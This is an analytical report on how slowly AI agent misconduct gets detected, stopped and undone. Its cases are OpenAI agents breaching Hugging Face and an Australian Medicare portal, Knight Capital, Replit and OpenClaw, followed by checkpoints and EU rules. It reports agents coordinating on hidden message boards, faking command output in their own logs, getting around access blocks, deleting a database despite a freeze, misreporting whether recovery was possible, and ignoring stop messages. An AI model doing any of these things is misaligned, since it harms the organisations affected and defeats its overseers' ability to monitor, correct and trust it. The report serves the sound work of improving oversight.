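The response on 5 July came closest to preventing the attack. But the incident response leaders didn't know about the message board or why it mattered, although on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier. The responders repaired the server, and the same kind of test went ahead. Within two days of the rebuild, agents had reached the internet again, and 16 hours after that they had a new message board.

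OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. That seems fair for 27 June. On that day, two weeks before the break-in, responders knew which agents were involved and what they were doing. The May episode is harder to judge because OpenAI doesn't explain how serious it looked at the time or whom the team told.

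The delay on 19 July was also harmful, because while responders investigated, agents read 956 entries in OpenAI's store of passwords and keys and created a new administrator account.

OpenAI also had monitoring that it wasn't using on these agents. It had focused its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding agents and paid less attention to research runs like these. Codex offers a pre-action check similar to Claude Code's auto mode. OpenAI later tried that check on recorded runs from the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and it already knew that the runs contained an attack.

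### 194 hours of reading

METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. A reviewer who spent 10 seconds on each would need

70,000 × 10 s = 700,000 s ≈ 194 hours

or almost five 40-hour weeks. The agents posted them in about five days, at an average of 580 an hour. She could read only 360 an hour. In the catch-up formula, that is a replay speed of about 0.6, so she would fall further behind even if she never slept.

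Ten seconds is also too short for most of the roughly 6,000 files, and METR found even the short messages hard to interpret without a lot of context. The about 1,300 transcripts are far longer, many of them several million tokens. If each were only a million tokens, someone reading 5.3 tokens a second would need 68,000 hours to read them all, or 34 years of full-time work.

But nobody had to read all this to stop the attack. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, so a single message was enough to show that the isolation had failed. One person could also have read the first three hours of traffic, 1,188 messages from 53 agents, in 3.3 hours. Most of the 194 hours would go into reconstructing what the agents had done.

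For that reconstruction, the investigators from METR and Redwood Research left most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an attacking agent had submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face under an innocent label, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The reviewing agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the attacking agents. METR found no case in which a reviewing agent had lied, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

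Checking an agent's comments against its log works only if the agent can't alter the log. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents had made a command appear to return a result that it hadn't returned. The cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but METR couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, since OpenAI supplied the transcripts, unless OpenAI's monitors read a different log.

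It is also unclear why much of the attack stopped. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board ended their runs at the same moment. All 11 of the main coordinators that METR identified were gone by early that morning. METR suspects that some outside process killed them. If the process was OpenAI's, the company interrupted the attack a week before discovering it.

METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and its own investigation. The account of the early warnings therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

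### The Medicare statistics portal

The Australian case involved much less activity and took much longer to discover. On 18 June, OpenAI was testing an agent by having it research public spending on medicines. The agent visited a statistics portal run by Services Australia for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked access to some information, the agent bypassed the restriction, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server.

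The dates below come mainly from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Only TechRadar gives the exact day in August.

| Stage | Date in 2026 | Days after access | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 18 June | 0 | The agent enters the portal |
| Detection by the developer | 11 August | 54 | OpenAI finds the breach while reviewing old runs |
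| Notice to the victim | 10 September | 84 | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| Response by the victim | 15 September | 89 | Services Australia informs the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber-security agency |
| Public disclosure | 23 September | 97 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach in New York |

The table has no row for detection by the victim because the government apparently learned of the breach from OpenAI's email. Albanese said investigators would look into why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

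The attack on Hugging Face was probably easier to notice. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the agents took tens of thousands of actions there over a weekend. A single agent looking for statistics on a portal built for researchers could easily pass for an ordinary visitor. The developer's own record of the agent's actions may be the only realistic way to discover an intrusion this hard to notice.

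The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI says the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that the agent reached patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles describes the impact as "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

The attack on Hugging Face prompted OpenAI to review its agents' past behaviour. During that review, OpenAI found the breach, which had gone unnoticed for 54 days. It then took another 30 days to tell the government, using a public mailbox where security researchers usually report possible flaws.

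OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That may explain the choice of mailbox, but not why they took a month to write.

### Three reasons for late discovery

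A developer may fail to report an intrusion because it has no record of it, because nobody has reviewed the record, or because whoever found the intrusion didn't pass the news on. Each cause needs a different remedy, but an outsider can't tell from the lack of a report which one applies.

A later review can only cover activity for which records exist. METR estimates that its transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. Technical resets had erased parts of many runs, and agents had also communicated elsewhere. KBC reports that Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts after the attack on Hugging Face and found no similar breach of Australian government sites, but the search couldn't cover sessions that Anthropic hadn't logged.

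Both intrusions by OpenAI agents left records that nobody reviewed in time. In the Hugging Face transcripts, agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, so a monitor reading it would have had plain evidence. Reviewing more runs, or reviewing them sooner, would reduce this kind of delay.

Faster monitoring would have let OpenAI discover the Medicare breach earlier, but it would not have shortened the 30 days between that discovery and OpenAI's email. Similarly, even with more alerts in June, the leaders would not have learned about the message board if the on-call staff kept that finding to themselves. To prevent such delays, a specific person has to be responsible for passing the finding on by a deadline.

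The advice of 27 June to let the test continue doesn't fit any of the three. The on-call staff had a record, had read it and had to advise on a response, but they misjudged the danger. Telling the leaders might have led to a better decision, but only if the leaders had understood the risk better than the staff did.

Outsiders sometimes can't tell which failure occurred. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that an independent research group had found OpenAI agents using a largely dormant German programming wiki as a message board. The agents had made more than 15,000 edits over about two months, and the wiki's moderators had started deleting the pages in June. Fortune's account doesn't establish whether OpenAI had no record of this, had a record but hadn't read it, or had chosen not to mention it. Other investigators found agents using more than ten previously undisclosed websites in a similar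 way, according to PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*.

### What OpenAI changed

In its August report, OpenAI said it was extending the monitoring of models' reasoning to training and test runs, and that it aimed to cover every run in which a model has tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging worrying activity. The most serious alerts page a person who can end the run, at any hour. Staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the activity.

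It is also working on software to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page, and on a way to halt all runs of a given type at once. Other planned rules will specify which behaviours staff must escalate, who may pause a run and who coordinates notices to outsiders.

The rule about pausing is probably the most important change, because staff would need a reason to let a test keep running. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody thought they needed to stop it.

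OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the system with this incident in mind, and the June alert came even earlier but did not stop the test.

The two half-hour limits add up to an hour. On 11 July, agents had Hugging Face's production credentials on their message board 26 minutes after first extracting information from its servers. A monitor that reacted only to the break-in could therefore have met both limits and still been too late to keep the credentials off the board. But agents had reached the internet against the rules on 8 July, more than three days earlier, so a monitor that reacted to that within an hour would have left plenty of time to stop them.

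By October, OpenAI had added real-time monitoring of models in training, which raised an alarm if they used the internet in unintended ways. Kwon told the inquiry that this had allowed OpenAI to warn the New South Wales government of another intrusion within 48 hours. If the 48 hours started with the intrusion, that is much faster than 84 days, though the monitoring didn't prevent the intrusion. He also said OpenAI would now notify affected organisations immediately, even before it fully understood what had happened, and would support mandatory reporting.

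OpenAI is still reviewing its older records. The Straits Times reports that the review goes back to tests from November 2025. If OpenAI finds an intrusion from that month, the affected organisation will have gone at least ten months without hearing about it.

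## Stopping and undoing an automated system's actions

OpenAI's staff misjudged what they saw when they let the test continue on 27 June. At Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, senior staff noticed unwanted shares building up in one of the firm's accounts as soon as the market opened on 1 August 2012. But Knight's system kept trading for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

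### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In its 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission traced the failure to an incomplete software update. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones for the exchanges. Its eight servers still held the code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop it once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and never retested Power Peg.

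In 2012, Knight's programmers gave a new trading programme the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician then copied the new code to seven servers and missed the eighth, and nobody checked his work. On the eighth server, any order with the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter.

The first warnings came before the market opened. From about 8:01 to 9:30, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

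After the market opened, the faulty code turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Senior staff watched the positions grow on a monitoring tool that showed trades only after they had happened. The tool didn't display the account's limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

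Knight's technology team looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, a sensible first guess after a bad update. But customers' orders still carried the flag, which now started Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse.

Knight's staff could have disconnected the router from the market without diagnosing the problem. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for when to do so.

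Averaged over the 45 minutes, the loss was

$460 million / 45 ≈ $10.2 million a minute

Knight realised the loss on the positions it was left with, so it didn't lose the money at a steady rate. The average still gives a rough idea of how much an earlier stop would have saved.

The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved by at least 30%, and let the others stand. When the router stopped, Knight had net purchases of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks. In another 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it would have to buy back. Cancelling every trade would have taken bargains away from people who had made them in good faith, so Knight had to close its positions by trading and bear the cost.

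### A limit before the trade

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this, the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the SEC adopted in November 2010. It requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to stop certain orders before they reach the market, including orders that would take a customer or the firm over a pre-set credit or capital limit, have an unreasonable price or size, or look like duplicates. Brokers must also review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year.

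Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that received the unwanted shares, but nothing connected the limit to the router. The purchases and sales totaled $6.65 billion. If they built up evenly, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, and the account passed its limit within the first second. An automatic block at the limit would have stopped the trading before anyone had read the figure on the screen.

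The SEC also suggests a simpler control, which compares the orders leaving the router with those entering it. It would have worked even if nobody knew about Power Peg, because 212 orders were coming in and millions were going out.

In October 2013, the SEC announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the agency's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). Knight had lost about that much every 70 seconds, on average, during the incident.

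Limits of this kind also work for agents when the harm is easy to count. The harness can block the agent from spending more than $200 or deleting more than 50 files without approval, even if nobody is watching. These limits don't help when a single ordinary-looking action does all the damage.

### A code freeze at Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit's coding agent. He had declared a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any changes to the live system. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

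The freeze was a stop command given in advance. It failed because it was only an instruction, and the agent could still access the database. Lemkin learned about the deletion too late to stop it.

When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback function couldn't restore databases. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked, according to his post, which LatestLY reproduced. In *Remediation*, an essay on repairing the damage from agents' mistakes, Vanlightly considers him lucky to have ignored the agent's advice. Replit's guide, which The Stack quotes, already stated that a rollback also reverts database changes.

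The agent was thus wrong about whether its mistake could be undone, and this kind of error can add to the damage. A user who believes the data is gone may start rebuilding it by hand or let the backup expire. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim.

According to the same guide, a rollback discards everything done since the checkpoint, including the user's own edits. A late rollback therefore loses more work than an early one. If the developer in the web shop case returned the whole project to its state just before 10:04, she would lose half an hour of mostly sound work. Restoring only the configuration file would keep that work, as long as none of it depended on the edit.

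Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its rollbacks and add a mode in which the agent could only plan. Separating the databases is the strongest of these measures, because an agent can't delete a live database it can't access, however it interprets its instructions.

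### "STOP OPENCLAW"

Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, saw her agent's mistake as it happened. In February 2026, she was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini at home. She asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that this had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

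Yue's real inbox was much bigger. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), she explained that the inbox's size triggered "compaction", in which the software condenses a long conversation to make room for more. The condensed version left out her instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk.

Yue noticed almost at once. Her screenshot shows that at 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one with a comment about looping until everything old was gone. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. Afterwards she told the agent that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

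The screenshot doesn't show why the messages failed. They may have waited for a running command to finish, as messages to Claude Code do, or the model may have received them and carried on. Either way, Yue was sending her stop command through the program she was trying to stop. Killing the processes worked because the operating system ended them without the agent having to read or obey anything.

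A test version of the software dated the day after Yue's post changed how it handles such messages. In its release notes, OpenClaw (2026) lists "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" among the phrases that now end a run, even with exclamation marks added. Yue had used both phrases, though the notes don't mention her. The phrase must still be the whole message, so a request such as "please stop by the bakery's website" doesn't end a run. But a frightened user may not type one of the approved phrases. "Stop don't do anything", for instance, isn't among the examples in the notes. A stop button would avoid this problem if it acted on the program directly instead of sending the model another message.

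Goldman reports that Yue lost her entire inbox. That may be an exaggeration, because one command in the screenshot was to trash only messages older than 15 February that weren't on a list to keep. The account was on Gmail, where users can recover deleted messages from the Trash for 30 days, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*. If the agent only moved messages to the Trash, Yue could have restored them, but Goldman doesn't report whether she did.

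Yue called the accident a "rookie mistake", which understates the software's role, since it had discarded the one instruction that made the task safe. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes the researcher Kate Crawford, who uses "accountability laundering" to describe companies blaming the algorithm when something goes wrong. Crawford wants an end-to-end record that shows what failed and who is responsible.

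### What a late reviewer can still do

The value of a late review depends heavily on what the reviewer can still do about the action she finds. Yue saw the damage in time but couldn't stop it by phone. Lemkin found out too late to stop anything but got his data back. Staff at Knight watched the trading from the start but could neither stop it quickly nor reverse it.

| What the reviewer can do | Examples | What remains afterwards |
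|---|---|---|
| Discard a draft | An unsent email, a plan, a proposed code change that nobody has accepted | Nothing outside the draft |
| Restore a checkpoint | An edited file, a deleted database with a backup, email in the Trash | The loss of later work, if the restore covers it |
| Compensate for the effect | A payment, an unwanted share purchase, a wrong announcement | The cost of the refund, sale or correction, and whatever people did in the meantime |
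| Nothing | A private message that a stranger has read, a published secret | The whole effect, though she may be able to prevent more |

Keeping an action in the first row often takes little extra work. One consultant told Goldman about a client who wanted to automate his letters to investors. The agent wrote good drafts, but a person had to decide whether to send them because the agent couldn't detect when an investor was losing interest. The client still saved most of the writing time, and bad drafts did him no harm.

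An action can also move down the table with time. Email that an agent has put in the Trash belongs in the second row for 30 days. After that, the user can no longer restore it, although an administrator may have other options. If W is the time during which a reviewer can still undo an action and L is the oversight latency, she can undo it only if

L ≤ W

A weekly review easily meets that condition for the Trash. OpenAI took 54 days to discover its agent's visit to the Medicare portal, and an email deleted on the day of the visit would have been gone from the Trash by then.

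For other actions, W depends on what people do. If an agent changes a shared file and nobody opens it, restoring the old version fully undoes the change. If a colleague has already copied a wrong price from the file into a customer's contract, somebody has to correct the contract too. An organisation therefore can't permanently classify its agent's tools as reversible or irreversible, because reversibility also depends on who will use the result and how soon.

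### How a checkpoint works

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state at a particular moment. The software may save everything or only what has changed since the previous checkpoint. Restoring a checkpoint replaces the current state with the saved one, and work continues from there.

A checkpoint can save the agent's conversation, plans and notes, or the files or database it works with. Replit's rollbacks cover both, according to the company's guide. Restoring only the agent would have left Lemkin's database empty and erased the agent's record of emptying it.

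A checkpoint can't restore anything outside the system that made it. When an agent sends an email, the recipient's server receives a copy that the sender's software has no authority to delete. Restoring a checkpoint from before the email was sent will still remove it from the agent's sent folder, which may mislead the next reviewer into thinking it never went out.

Similarly, restoring a page doesn't undo a leak if someone has already copied the secret. Suppose an agent posts a password on a public page at 10:05, a stranger copies it at 10:06, and a reviewer restores the page at 10:30. The reviewer can make the copy useless by changing the password, but that doesn't reverse anything the stranger has already done with it. If the agent leaks a medical record instead, the reviewer has no similar way to make the copy useless.

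Restoring an agent from a checkpoint can cause it to repeat an action that has effects outside the system. Suppose the software saves a checkpoint at 10:00, the agent pays a €500 invoice at 10:05, and it then damages a file at 10:10. The reviewer restores the checkpoint to repair the file. The agent's restored notes list the invoice as unpaid, so the agent pays it again. Wang and colleagues warn that agents restored by current checkpoint software can repeat payments in this way.

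Ordinary software prevents such repeats by attaching a key to each request, so that the recipient can recognise a duplicate and ignore it. Wang and colleagues point out that this is less reliable with an agent because the model rewrites the request each time. If the software calculates the key from the wording, "Invoice 118, €500" and "€500 for invoice no. 118" get different keys, and both payments go through. A key based on the invoice number would still work despite the change of wording, as would a list of completed payments that the software keeps outside the checkpoint and shows to the agent after a restore.

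Even when an agent's actions have had no outside effects, restoring it to an earlier state may not fix the problem. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56 others, the error was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. A reviewer who restores a checkpoint usually has to change the instructions as well.

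A deviation was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the faulty state. Similarly, staff at Knight restored the old software on seven servers while incoming orders still carried the flag that made that software dangerous.

### Undo as a design for agents

In 2024, Shishir Patil and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed GoEx, an early attempt to design undo into language-model agents. They argued that people often find it easier to judge an action by its result than to check generated code before it runs, so GoEx runs the action, shows the user what happened and lets her undo it.

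To undo an action, the system needs a second action that reverses it. A developer can supply this reversing action, or the language model can propose it. Deleting a calendar entry reverses creating it, but deleting a file can't be reversed unless the software saved a copy first. When an action can't be reversed, GoEx relies on damage confinement, which means limiting what the agent can reach. For example, an agent might have permission to read email but not to send it.

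The proposal makes clear that people can safely judge an action's results later only if they can reverse the action or the possible damage is acceptably small. Its weak point is that a model that writes its own undo actions may be as mistaken about them as Replit's agent was about the rollback, so somebody should test them before they are needed.

Products and research tools now offer parts of this design. Replit lets users roll back changes, and it separates live and development databases to limit the damage an agent can do. AgentGUI and VibeTrace can also return to an earlier state. All of these tools work on data that the platform controls. An agent's software can reverse a payment or delete a message on another service only if that service offers a refund or delete command, and even then the recipient may already have acted.

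A developer can sometimes keep a task reversible for longer by moving actions with outside effects to the end. For example, an agent that has to update a price list and email customers about it can finish the list first and leave the emails as drafts. The developer can then restore the list as often as she likes before anyone receives a message. This doesn't work when the agent needs the customers' answers to finish the list.

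### Logs and stop buttons in EU law

The EU's AI Act requires both record-keeping and a way to stop high-risk AI systems. Article 12 requires developers to build these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risky situations and monitor the system in use. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

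Six months of logs would have been enough to discover something like the Medicare breach, but not necessarily enough for OpenAI's current review, which goes back almost a year. Article 12 also doesn't set a deadline for reading the logs. Knight's 97 emails accurately recorded the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

Article 14 of the Act, which covers human oversight, requires a way to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. A chat message that an agent can ignore would be hard to defend as such a procedure. Killing every process stops the agent, but not always in a safe state. The overseer must also be able to reverse the system's output, as far as that is appropriate and proportionate. The article doesn't require every effect outside the system to be reversible, and some effects, such as a sent email, can't be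 reversed.

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or is intended as a safety component of one, or if its intended use is in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but they aren't automatically high-risk. An agent that sorts a private inbox or writes code for a web shop normally wouldn't be high-risk, while one that decides university admissions could be.

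The duties do not apply yet either. In 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

*Regulating AI Agents* finds the Act's approach to oversight poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people. Speed is one reason to agree. At its average rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $51 million even if someone had pressed a stop button after five minutes. The American rule requires brokers to block such orders in software before they reach the market. Article 14 requires oversight to match a system's risks and autonomy, which could justify an automatic limit, but it leaves the choice of measures largely to the developer and the user.
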